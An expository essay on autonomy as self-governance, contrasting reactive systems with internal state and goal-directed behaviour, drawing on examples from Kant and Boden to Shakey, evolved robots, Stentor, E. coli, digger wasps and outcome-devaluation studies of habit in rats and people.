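# Autonomy as self-governance in organisms and artificial systems, and how it differs from reacting to the environment

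## The word autonomy and the puzzle it raises

Autonomy is self-governance. A system is autonomous to the degree that its behaviour is directed by its own inner mechanisms and standards, rather than by the current state of its surroundings or by a person who built or commands it. Philosophers have long applied the idea to states and persons. Biologists now apply it to organisms, and engineers to robots and software. In these newer cases, it is hard to say what separates a system that governs itself from one that only reacts to its surroundings.

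### Cities, persons and machines

The word *autonomy* comes from the Greek *autonomia*, which joins the words for "self" and "law". According to Dagger's *Autonomy* (2001), Greek writers typically applied it to a political unit, above all the city-state. The Cambridge Greek Lexicon defines the matching adjective, *αὐτόνομος*, as "with one's own laws" and cites the historians Herodotus and Thucydides, who applied it to peoples and cities free from outside rule. It also lists odder cases, including a youth independent of his guardian and a constitution without a king. In all of these, the word marks the absence of an external ruler. In Sophocles' tragedy *Antigone*, however, the Chorus applies the word to Antigone as she goes to her death for burying her brother against the king's order. She is following a law of her own, though she is hardly free of the king who has condemned her.

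The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant built his ethics on this personal use. He called a will autonomous when it obeys a law it gives itself, and heteronomous when it takes its law from elsewhere, such as from a ruler or a pastor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Autonomy*, he also counted a person's own inclinations and feelings as external to the will. Someone who simply acts on an appetite therefore acts heteronomously.

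Kant places hunger outside the self that governs, even though hunger arises inside the body. Most modern accounts of personal autonomy include more in the self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the autonomous person as one whose guiding desires and considerations belong to an authentic self and do not simply come from outside. On either view, to claim that something governs itself, we have to decide what counts as part of it, and the same is true of ants and robots.

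In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) trace the word from Greek cities to persons, biology and robotics, but doubt that these uses descend clearly from one another. The word had several meanings by the time it was applied to machines. Engineers often use it to mean only that a machine does its task without a person stepping in, which is better called unsupervised operation. One school of theoretical biology uses it to mean that a living thing produces and maintains itself. In *Autonomy*, a review of the term's use in artificial life research, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no agreed definition, but they thought most uses shared a concern with self-governance.

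A system can be autonomous in one of these senses but not in another. Froese and colleagues point out that, in the broadest engineering usage, even a remotely controlled Mars explorer can count as an "autonomous agent", although a person on Earth decides where it goes. A robot with its battery and computer on board may work without anyone's help and still not govern itself, because it carries out a course of action that its experimenter specified in full.

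### System, environment and internal state

A *system* is any set of connected parts that someone chooses to treat as a unit. Its *environment* is everything outside the system that can affect it or be affected by it. If the system is a thermostat on a living-room wall, its environment includes the air in the room, the heater, the weather and the householder.

*Input* is what reaches the system from the environment at a given moment. The thermostat has two inputs, the air temperature and the dial setting. In the simplest design, it turns the heater on whenever the air is colder than the setting and off whenever the air is warmer. A system like this, whose action at each moment depends only on its present input, is a *reactive system*.

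Many real thermostats turn the heater on and off at different temperatures to keep it from flickering. With the dial at 20 degrees, for example, the heat comes on below 19 and goes off above 21. When the air is at exactly 20, the heater is on if the room has been warming up from 19 and off if it has been cooling down from 21. The input is the same in both cases, so predicting what the thermostat does requires knowing which way its switch was already set. The switch position is the thermostat's *internal state*, which in general means whatever inside a system carries over from one moment to the next and affects what it does.

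To *control* something is to determine, within some range, what it does. A thermostat controls a heater. But the householder controls the thermostat through the dial, the air temperature determines from minute to minute whether the switch turns on or off, and the manufacturer fixed in advance how the switch responds to both. Hardly anyone would say that the thermostat governs itself, and there are two separate reasons to deny it. Its surroundings drive its behavior, and someone else set the rule for how it responds.

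(Not everyone who writes about agents excludes it. Froese and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stan Franklin, for whom any autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", has the single concern of what to do next. They recommend reading such talk of concerns and agendas as loose metaphor.)

### Two intuitions that pull apart

The two reasons are compatible in the thermostat, but Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, saw that they had come to conflict in research on artificial agents. *Autonomy and Artificiality* (Boden, 1993) opens with quotations from the writer Studs Terkel's interviews with American workers, in which a spot welder calls himself a machine, a bank teller feels caged, and workers of every kind use the phrase "I'm a robot". Boden observes that they assumed personal autonomy was part of what sets human beings apart from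 animals and machines, and they felt that jobs without it threatened their worth.

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought autonomy was an illusion. As a behaviourist, he explained what animals and people do by the conditions in their surroundings, without appeal to an inner self that decides. In a 1971 book, he argued that to speak of human dignity is to credit people with generating their own achievements, and that this credit has no basis because the environment is in control, not "autonomous man".

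Skinner and the workers share the first of Boden's two intuitions, that behaviour is not autonomous if the surroundings fix it. They disagree about whether people are autonomous because Skinner believes that surroundings fix what people do, whereas the workers believe that theirs normally do not.

The second comes from engineers. From the late 1980s, researchers built what they called *situated* robots, which have no detailed plan of action and whose bodies and circuits produce suitable behaviour in direct response to their surroundings. The builders described these robots as autonomous agents. Older robots, which worked out a plan in software and then carried it out, seemed to them far less autonomous. Boden writes that, on this view, a machine controlled by an internal plan is "a mere puppet".

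So one side objects to control by the surroundings, while the other welcomes it as a release from control by a plan. Rodney Brooks, the best known of the situated roboticists, plainly welcomed it. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of his work, quotes his remark that to a large extent "the state of the world determines the action of the Creature". Brooks was describing a good design, but Skinner could have used nearly the same sentence to argue that autonomy does not exist.

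### The ant on the beach

An example from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, supports the first intuition. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969), Simon describes an ant crossing a beach shaped by wind and waves. It angles right to climb a small dune more easily, goes around a pebble, stops to exchange information with another ant, and makes its way home along a path of short, irregular segments. Simon imagines sketching the path and showing it to a friend without a label. The friend might think it was the track of a skier on a rocky slope, a boat beating upwind among islands, or even a student's search for a proof in geometry.

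Simon explains such a path without assuming an elaborate mind, though it looks like the work of one. The ant cannot see far, so it meets each obstacle as it comes and probes for a way round or over it, with little regard for what lies beyond. He concludes that the path's complexity is in the surface of the beach, not in the ant. As a check, he proposes a machine of the ant's size, with similar legs and senses, and asks how different its behaviour would be. The machine would follow a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes obliquely and going round obstacles it cannot cross. The ant's cells are very complicated, but he suspects that those details hardly matter to its path.

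Simon then put "man" in place of "ant" and kept the rest of the sentence. On this view, a human being, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple, and the apparent complexity of his behavior mostly reflects his environment. This unsettles people because if the environment explains everything a person does, the person seems to have contributed nothing that deserves credit.

But Simon's text supports a narrower conclusion. His ant has "a general sense of where home lies", and its path shows an underlying direction. He says that another small creature on the same beach might follow much the same path, but only if its home is in the same place. If the nest were moved, the path would change even though the beach had not. The beach therefore explains why the path is crooked but not why the ant is heading where it is. Boden summarises the ant's behaviour as a series of simple and immediate reactions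 to the local terrain, which fits the detours but leaves out the homing. An ant with a sense of where home lies is, to that extent, more than a reactive system.

The extension to human beings also depends on where Simon drew the boundary between a person and their surroundings. He saw that people hold an enormous amount of information in memory, but he counted this memory mainly as part of the surroundings to which a person adapts. What remains inside is then simple. A reader who counts memory as internal can accept all of Simon's evidence about human thinking and still conclude that much of what people do comes from within them. Simon and this reader would disagree about what belongs to the person, much as Kant and his successors disagree over appetite.

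### The robot with a plan

Simon also contributed to the opposite tradition. Boden notes that most of his colleagues ignored the ant and followed his earlier computer simulations of problem-solving, which treated thought as internal processing of goals and plans and left out the surroundings. Robots built on this model planned their actions before carrying them out.

The most famous of them was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder and whisker-like touch sensors. It received commands by radio from a large computer in the same building. Shakey operated in rooms that the reports call "real, but contrived". The only objects were specially made blocks and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. Light walls and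 floors and overhead lamps eliminated nearly all shadows, and the team chose floor tiles with no markings that the camera could detect.

A person gave Shakey a job, such as blocking a particular doorway with a particular box, by typing it in English on a teletype. One program translated the sentence into a formula of logic that would be true once the job was done. A second program, STRIPS, started from a model of the rooms, doors and boxes, made up of 170 statements, and searched for a series of actions that would make the formula true. A suitable plan for blocking the doorway had five steps: go to the first door, pass through it, go to the next door, pass through that, and push the box into place. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described the actions themselves as preprogrammed.

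It is easy to see this robot as a puppet. Someone typed in its goal, and programmers supplied its model of the world and specified every action, including the conditions under which the action would work and the effects it would have. Robots of this type could fail badly when the world differed from the model. Boden describes them as slow and limited to toy worlds, where an unforeseen detail could halt them or trap them in useless repetition.

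The puppet comparison is unfair to Shakey in one respect, because Shakey could adjust its plans as it acted. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot must monitor how its plan is going whenever its software cannot fully model the world outside. Shakey did this with another program, PLANEX. After each action, PLANEX looked for the step closest to the goal that the current situation allowed and ran it next. This could mean repeating an earlier step after a failed push or skipping steps that luck had made unnecessary. When no remaining step would work, PLANEX returned the problem to STRIPS for a new plan. STRIPS also stored old plans in a general form, with blanks in place of the particular rooms and boxes, and could use them as parts of later plans. Shakey's actions therefore depended partly on the state of the room and partly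 on its own past.

Shakey made its own plan, but people had written its goal, its repertoire of actions and the system that combined those actions into plans, so any argument that Shakey was a puppet has to rest on what they wrote. The project's own reports compared the preprogrammed actions to instincts, such as an animal's built-in ability to walk or eat. Ants did not choose their repertoire either. If an unchosen repertoire is enough to make something a puppet, then ants are puppets too, and situated roboticists can no longer use them as their favourite model of an autonomous creature.

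The same objection applies to the situated robots. Boden reports the argument in their favour, which is that they act well because their own physical structure suits the problems they are likely to meet, rather than because a person has imposed complex software on a general-purpose body. But she also says that in 1993 engineers still crafted most of these robots by hand. A designer who wires a response into a robot's circuits determines what it will do at least as firmly as one who writes the response into a program.

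Both intuitions are reasonable, and they do not strictly contradict each other. A system can be heteronomous, or governed from outside, because its surroundings dictate each move or because its maker dictated the moves in advance. But the obvious way to reduce either kind of control increases the other. An engineer who wants a robot to depend less on its surroundings gives it more internal machinery, all of which somebody has to design. An engineer who wants to free the robot from the designer's plan leaves more of its behaviour to the surroundings. If these were the only two options, nothing could be autonomous, including people. Boden avoids this conclusion by denying that autonomy is all or nothing. In her view it has several dimensions and many degrees, so a creature can be highly autonomous in one respect and much less so in another.

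## What it means to merely react

The simple thermostat is reactive, while the one with separate on and off temperatures has internal state. A little notation makes this difference exact.

Let x(t) stand for everything that reaches a system from its environment at moment t, and a(t) for what the system does at that moment. The system is reactive if a fixed rule f gives its action from its present input alone:

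a(t) = f(x(t))

A system with internal state, written s(t), needs two rules:

a(t) = f(x(t), s(t))

s(t+1) = g(s(t), x(t))

The rule f now depends on both the state and the input. The rule g computes the new state from the previous state and the input, so an input can affect the system's behavior long after that input has ended. In the second thermostat, s is the position of the switch, and g keeps s unchanged whenever the air temperature is between the two thresholds.

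The wiring that makes a system follow f also persists from moment to moment. It does not count as state while it stays the same, because an observer who has learned f never needs to check the wiring again. If experience can change the wiring, the wiring is part of s.

A reactive system can act partly by chance and still be reactive. If it draws a new, independent random number at every moment, the current input determines only the odds of each action. Once that input is known, the system's history still does not help predict what it will do. A system that stores the result of a coin toss and uses it later is not merely reactive, because the stored result is internal state.

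The definition suggests testing a system by giving it the same input after two different histories and comparing what it does. If its actions or their probabilities differ, it has internal state. If they match, it may still have internal state that some other history would have revealed. The experimenter also has to make sure that the input was the same both times, which is often the hard part with living things.

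### A light in a corridor

Psychologists study short-term memory with tasks in which an animal must respond to a signal after a delay. Roboticists have borrowed one of these tasks and call it the road sign problem. A robot drives along a corridor and passes a light on its left or right. When it reaches a T-junction at the far end, it can no longer see the light, but it should turn towards the side where the light appeared.

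Suppose the junction looks the same to the robot in both cases. A reactive robot must act the same way in both, so if the light is equally often on either side, it turns correctly half the time. Choosing at random does not help, because if the robot turns left with probability p, its chance of turning correctly is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. With one bit of internal state, s, the robot can turn correctly every time. It sets s to 0 for a light on the left and 1 for a light on the right, leaves s unchanged until the junction, and turns according to its value.

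But this argument assumes that the junction looks the same in both cases, and a robot can make it look different. For example, a robot could steer towards any light it senses and keep close to any wall it is near. A light on the left would bring it to the left wall, which it would then follow round the corner to the left. This robot has no memory and acts only on its present input, yet it always turns the correct way.

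In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme (2002) obtained a solution of this kind without designing it. They simulated a small two-wheeled robot with eight proximity sensors and two light sensors. A neural network controlled its motors and could replace its own connection weights during a run. The researchers bred these networks for 1,000 generations, favouring those that solved the most mazes without touching a wall or entering a dead end. In the simplest maze, the successful network never changed its weights. When the light was on the left, the robot followed the left wall to the goal. Otherwise, it drove on until it faced the far wall of the junction, then turned right.

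When the task was to turn away from the light, the network did use internal state. By default the robot again drove straight on and turned right at the far wall, which was correct if the light had been on the left. A light on the right gradually raised the activity of one unit in the network until it triggered a switch to a second set of weights, which made the robot follow the left wall. Each set of weights on its own is a reactive rule, and the robot's memory of the light is stored in which rule is active.

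The hardest maze had two lights followed by two junctions. In three cases out of four there, something other than a light triggered the switch to new weights, often the robot coming up against a wall. The new weights suited the turns the robot still had to make but did not correspond to the lights it had passed. Ziemke and Thieme conclude that short-term memory need not contain a stand-in for the original stimulus. Internal state is therefore a weaker requirement than an inner picture of the world, which the situated roboticists wanted to do without.

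### Where the wall-following robot keeps its bit

Other researchers have found the same strategy in other tasks. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, evolved robots in a double T-maze and found that they always came to use reactive strategies of this sort. Each robot acted so that its relation to the environment stored what it would need later, which the researchers call cognitive offloading. This made it easier for the robots to evolve internal state as well. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, gave a simulated agent a reactive controller and two tasks that seem, from outside, to need internal state: orienting itself by sight when its sensory input could be inverted, and telling objects apart. The agent's recent interactions with its surroundings explained how it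 managed both. They argue that the behaviour of a system with a body has properties that nobody could deduce from its controller alone.

So whether a system counts as reactive depends on where someone draws its boundary. The wall-following robot stores its bit in its position relative to the corridor. The controller alone is reactive, because the position is then part of its environment, but the robot and corridor together form a system with state. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides an agent's state into its perception of the World and the condition of its Self, meaning its hardware, software and knowledge. On this division, the wall-follower's bit is on the World side, because the robot has access to it only through the wall it currently senses.

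The choice of boundary has practical consequences. If someone moves the wall-follower to the opposite wall halfway along the corridor, it will turn the wrong way at the junction. A robot that stores the bit in its circuits will still turn correctly if it can find the junction. Both robots have a record of the light, but the wall-follower's record is its position, so anything that can push it sideways can rewrite that record. That seems a good reason to treat only the record in the circuits as the robot's own. For organisms, the natural boundary is the surface of the body, so a full stomach counts as internal state even though it lies outside the nervous system.

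There are also many mixed cases. *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) describes agents whose internal state records only their own earlier actions. If such an agent always behaves a certain way in a certain kind of place, the record also indirectly indicates where it has been.

### Vehicles and layered robots

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave clear examples of reactive systems in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, a set of thought experiments about toy machines. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and a motor driving each of its two rear wheels. In one version, each sensor controls the wheel on its own side, and more light makes the wheel turn faster. A lamp on the right then speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns left, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the same lamp speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp and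 accelerates into it. Braitenberg jokingly called the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive. Both fit a(t) = f(x(t)) exactly if the wheels are assumed to respond instantly and have no momentum. Later vehicles in the book no longer fit this equation because they have parts that work as memory.

Boden cites Braitenberg and Brooks together for the idea that the intelligence of situated robots is in the hardware. But by the definition above, Brooks's robots are not reactive. He built them in layers that run at the same time, each made of small machines with their own registers and timers. In an early robot, the lowest layer kept it from hitting things, and the layer above made it wander by picking a new random heading about every ten seconds. Even if the sonar gave the same reading one second and nine seconds after a new heading was picked, the robot's direction still depended on the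 stored heading, and how soon it would change course depended on the timer. So Brooks was right to say that the state of the world determines the Creature's action "to a large extent" rather than completely.

### Loeb, Jennings and a cell that changes its response

Biologists had a version of this dispute around 1900. The physiologist Jacques Loeb explained the movements of simple organisms as *tropisms*, a concept taken from plants, some of which turn their leaves until light falls on them evenly. According to the review *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Loeb and his students extended the idea to algae and animals. They treated many movements as reactions to light, gravity, a chemical or an electric current acting unevenly on the body. An animal that turns until both sides of its body receive equal light behaves much like Braitenberg's vehicle with crossed wires.

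The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings wanted mechanistic explanations of behaviour, but he saw behaviour in the pond-dwelling cell *Stentor roeseli* that a fixed rule from stimulus to movement could not produce. *Stentor* is shaped like a trumpet and anchors itself to debris with a holdfast of mucus. Jennings repeatedly released carmine powder near its mouth and reported that the cell first bent away, then altered the beating of its cilia (the hair-like structures that drive water towards its mouth), then contracted onto its holdfast, and finally let go and swam off. If the stimulus really stayed the same while the response changed, the response depended on the cell's internal state as well as on the stimulus.

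For decades, specialists doubted the result. In 1967 two psychologists failed to reproduce it, but they had been unable to obtain *S. roeseli* and used *S. coeruleus*, which prefers to swim freely and did so as soon as they applied the carmine. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, used *S. roeseli*. Carmine rarely worked for them either, so they delivered pulses of tiny polystyrene beads through a glass needle, waiting each time until the cell seemed to have returned to rest, and filmed what it did.

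Few cells went through the whole series in order. To look for a weaker pattern, the researchers counted behaviours and compared the counts with even odds. All 44 detachments in their analysis came after at least one contraction, and 30 came after bending or a change in the cilia. The milder response came first in 40 of the 44 cases where a cell both contracted and showed one of these milder responses.

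The 40 out of 44 result alone does not rule out a reactive cell, because a cell that chose at random with fixed odds would also tend to show its more common responses first. The detachments are harder to explain that way. The proportion of cells still attached fell by about half with each contraction, so a cell that had just contracted had about an even chance of detaching. Cells that had not contracted never detached, so a cell's odds of detaching depended on what it had already done.

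The coin toss also suggests that the cell uses little of its past to make this choice. If the chance of staying is ½ each time, one in eight cells should remain after three contractions (½ × ½ × ½), and a curve of this form fitted the data closely. Dexter and colleagues call the process memoryless, meaning that earlier contractions do not change the odds. The process is still not reactive in the sense used here, because the cell's state must depend on whether it has just contracted.

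The experiment is an imperfect test of reactivity because the bead suspension contained sodium azide, a toxic preservative. The researchers acknowledge that the cells may have been responding to its build-up over several pulses. If so, the input was changing too, and part of the record of earlier pulses was in the water, much as the wall-following robot's record was in its position. The researchers also did not set aside a fixed period to observe each cell undisturbed, although only 10 of 70 cells showed any of the four behaviours while they were observed before the first pulse.

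In habituation, an organism gradually stops responding to a harmless stimulus. Studying it with a mechanical stimulus avoids the chemical problem, because a tap leaves nothing behind in the water. The review *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that a *Stentor* learning to ignore such a stimulus goes through distinct changes of cell state. It also describes the slime mould *Physarum*, which can learn to ignore an unpleasant chemical and can pass on a conditioned response to another cell by fusing with it. Since the response transfers when the cells' contents mix, the record of it in *Physarum* must be somewhere inside the cell.

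### A bacterium that compares now with a moment ago

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is far smaller than *Stentor*, and biologists know in detail how its internal state works. It swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, broken by brief tumbles that point it in a new, largely random direction. As it swims, it compares concentrations of food over time and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down.

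Food molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface, and binding quickly makes a tumble less likely. A slower reaction then attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, which brings the tumbling rate back up to normal. Binding therefore reflects the concentration now, while the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration over the last few seconds. A simplified version of the update rule is

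s(t+1) = s(t) + k(x(t) − s(t))

where x is the concentration, s is the level of methylation on a matching scale, and k is a small fraction. The cell tumbles less when x is above s and more when x is below it.

An experimenter can run the test on this cell almost perfectly, by raising the concentration everywhere at once and holding it there. The bacterium tumbles less for a while and then goes back to its usual rate, although the concentration is still high. The same input has led to two different behaviours, and the methyl groups account for the difference. (The random direction of each tumble plays no part in this, since chance alone would leave the cell reactive.)

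### The wasp that repeats herself

Philosophers often use a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* as an example of a mindless animal. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again alone. In the familiar telling, one experimenter did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used it to describe the fear that human choices might be sphexish too.

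*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did report forty repetitions in 1879. But Fabre reported that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a different species and saw one wasp give up the visit after a few repetitions on each of three days. In a 1985 study, the largest that Keijzer found, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful because prey can easily get stuck in the nest if a wasp pulls it in backwards without checking.

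These trials are weak evidence for either side on whether the wasp is merely reacting. A wasp that repeats herself forty times could be reactive, with each step setting up the input that triggers the next, but a machine running a stored program would repeat itself too. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose version of the story philosophers copied, compared her behaviour to subroutines in a computer's permanent memory. A wasp that breaks the pattern on the fifth trial doesn't necessarily remember the first four, since a small fixed chance of skipping the visit would eventually produce the same result. The story is about rigidity, and whether she would change her behaviour if it stopped serving its purpose is a question about goal-directedness.

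Better evidence of internal state comes from a related wasp, *Ammophila adriaansei*, which the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends studied with his wife. The wasp looks after several nests at once and visits each without prey before deciding how many caterpillars to bring. The couple replaced natural burrows with plaster nests so they could change the contents. What a wasp found on an inspection influenced how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. She hunted out of sight of the nest, so she must have remembered something from the visit. Despite this memory, the species can also be very rigid. When the couple tried Fabre's trick on it, moving a caterpillar instead of a cricket, the wasps repeated themselves up to twenty times.

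### Why internal state is needed, and why it is not enough

Of these examples, only Braitenberg's simplest vehicles and a few robot controllers are strictly reactive. All the organisms have internal state, even the bacterium, which has no nervous system. Strict reactivity is probably rare in living things, because even a cell takes time to recover from what it has just done, and until then its past can affect its response. Simon's ant also has internal state if it can head for a nest it cannot currently sense, unless, like the wall-following robot, it relies on a record it has left outside itself, such as a scent trail.

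A system that governs itself needs internal state because, without it, what happens to the system cannot affect how it acts later. A system without internal state may still contribute a good deal to its own behaviour, in the sense that its rule f may be complicated. But anyone who controls its inputs can produce any response in its repertoire, at any time and in any order, without knowing its history. Such a system also cannot continue a course of action after the cue has gone, except by leaving a mark on its surroundings.

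Yet a single bit of memory, though enough to take a system out of the reactive class, gives it little self-governance. Whoever places the light in the corridor still decides which way the robot with memory will turn, and the memory only delays the effect. A wind-up clock is even less reactive, since its hands move without an outside signal, but the clockmaker fixed every movement in advance. Shakey also had a great deal of internal state, but this does not answer the charge that it was a puppet, because that charge never depended on its lacking a memory.

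## Goal-directed behaviour and how it is told from habit

A wind-up clock has internal state and is built to tell the time, but the time it shows has no effect on how it runs. If it is ten minutes slow, it keeps running at the same rate and stays slow. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, used the clock as an example of a machine that serves a purpose without behaving purposefully. They contrasted it with a torpedo that uses signals from its target to correct its course, so the result of one movement affects the next.

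For these writers, a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo touching a ship is an example. The system's error at any moment is the gap between the goal, y*, and its present state, y(t):

e(t) = y* − y(t)

On this account, behaviour is purposeful when the error controls it in a way that tends to reduce the error, an arrangement engineers call negative feedback. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried during the war to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

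The definition explains how behaviour can reach the same result from many starting points, as when someone lifts a glass to drink. It also explains one way purposeful behaviour can fail. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may show no obvious problem at rest, but when they lift a glass, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine swings in the same way when each correction overshoots. The definition also removes an old objection to talk of purpose in science, that it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. Under this definition, only the present error has to affect what the torpedo does.

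But many things meet this definition, including thermostats and homing missiles. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not see this as a problem, because they wanted one scheme for machines and organisms. They drew finer distinctions within it, for example between an amoeba, which follows a source to its current position, and a cat, which runs to where the mouse will be. The approach still has defenders. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* describes organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive.

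Even the simplest thermostat, which is reactive, can correct its error because the room's temperature already reflects what the heater has done. Having a purpose in the 1943 sense therefore does not require internal state, and the clock has internal state but no purpose.

Psychologists reserve the term *goal-directed behaviour* for behaviour that adjusts to changes both in the means to an outcome and in the outcome's value. A thermostat adjusts to neither. If an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake, it will turn the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. If the family moves out and nobody needs the warmth any more, the thermostat will go on heating empty rooms until someone turns the dial.

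### The lever and the spoiled food

Hungry rats soon learn to press a lever that delivers food. The pressing looks purposeful, but it could be a habit, which in this field means a link from a stimulus to a response. If it is a habit, the sight of the lever triggers a press because pressing was rewarded before, and the link contains no information about what the reward was. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) lists two requirements for goal-directed action. The animal must know that the action produces the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate that outcome in light of its present needs.

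The two explanations predict different things if the food loses its appeal while the lever is out of reach. Adams and Dickinson tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). According to *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019), the rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then took the lever away and made each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds, until it refused that kind. Finally, they put the lever back but delivered no pellets. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones.

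This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Both groups had been ill and had learned to avoid a food, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains why one group pressed less. The lever was empty because pellets would have let the rats discover that pressing now led to something disgusting, which would have weakened even a pure habit. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever gave sugar, and that sugar was now repulsive.

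A thermostat also changes what it does as soon as someone turns its dial, but it does not combine anything, because the dial acts directly on the switch. The rat's illness was connected to the lever only through the pellets.

### Rats that keep pressing

Rats do not always pass this test. After moderate training they work less for a spoiled food, but after extensive training they may keep pressing the lever for it. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 1982 paper by Adams for this effect of overtraining, and a later paper that disagrees. Psychologists say such a response has developed "behavioural autonomy", meaning it no longer depends on the value of its outcome. This is close to the opposite of self-governance, because whoever controls the cue can produce the response whether or not the animal wants the outcome. A habit that has stopped changing is a reactive rule, although the rat as a whole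 is not a reactive system.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that overtraining produces habits because the rat no longer experiences a connection between changes in how much it presses the lever and changes in how much food it gets. On this view, the amount of training does not matter in itself. If the view is right, a reward schedule that obscures the connection from the start should produce habits sooner.

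On a *ratio* schedule, every press has the same chance of paying off. If B is the number of presses per minute and n is that chance, the number of pellets per minute is

Y = nB

With n at 1/20, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns one pellet, and a rat that presses 40 times earns two. On an *interval* schedule, a pellet becomes available after an average wait t and stays there until the next press collects it. A common formula for this case is

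Y = B / (tB + a)

where a depends on the conditions of the experiment. If t is one minute and a is 1, then 20 presses a minute earn 0.95 pellets and 40 presses earn 0.98. The second rat does twice the work for almost nothing.

Perez and Dickinson report a 1983 experiment that compared ratio and interval schedules while matching the probability that a lever press would produce food. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. However, rats trained on interval schedules with two levers for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation, while rats with a single lever did not.

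Dickinson's view helps explain why some rats stay goal-directed for so long. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule. Drinking alcohol beforehand still reduced their pressing after 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, although individual rats varied. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported similar persistence decades earlier in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*.

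Other experiments suggest that insensitivity to devaluation can have causes that have little to do with repetition. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press a lever while hungry and were then tested when full. After modest training, they pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets when full, so they apparently had to learn what the pellets were worth in that state. After longer training, this experience made no difference. A second study traced the change to how much the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry. The kind of food may also matter. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, five rats working for sucrose became insensitive to devaluation and five working for grain pellets did not, though the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

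### People who stop pressing

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that overtraining produced habits in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, on an interval schedule, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. When they went back to the keys, the three-day group's key pressing was less sensitive to the change in the snacks' value than the one-day group's.

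de Wit and colleagues tried to repeat this experiment in New York with 64 people and in Amsterdam with 51. In New York, the one-day group made an average of 1,897 presses in training and the three-day group 8,642. In Amsterdam, the averages were 2,105 and 11,407. At both sites, people shifted their pressing away from the snack they were full of, and they did so about equally after one day and after three. The researchers also compared a statistical model in which length of training altered this sensitivity with one in which it did not. The data favoured the model without the effect by a factor of almost four in each city, which counts as moderate evidence.

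The experimenters had also tried three other tasks. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. When the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other. Students who had practised each signal 33 times did no worse than those who had practised it twice. Another task replaced the shocks with loud noises and gave some people 96 trials with each signal. In the third, participants earned coins that then lost their value in a pretend stock market crash. Responses they had practised 160 times were no harder to withhold than those practised 32 times. The statistical evidence against an overtraining effect was moderate in the coin game but inconclusive in the shock and noise experiments.

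These failures do not show that people lack habits. Participants in every experiment made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, but longer training did not increase these responses. The training may have been too short, since a diary study cited by de Wit and colleagues found that everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form. People may also have formed the habit and overridden it. Devaluation cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a strong habit and weak goal-directed control produce the same score.

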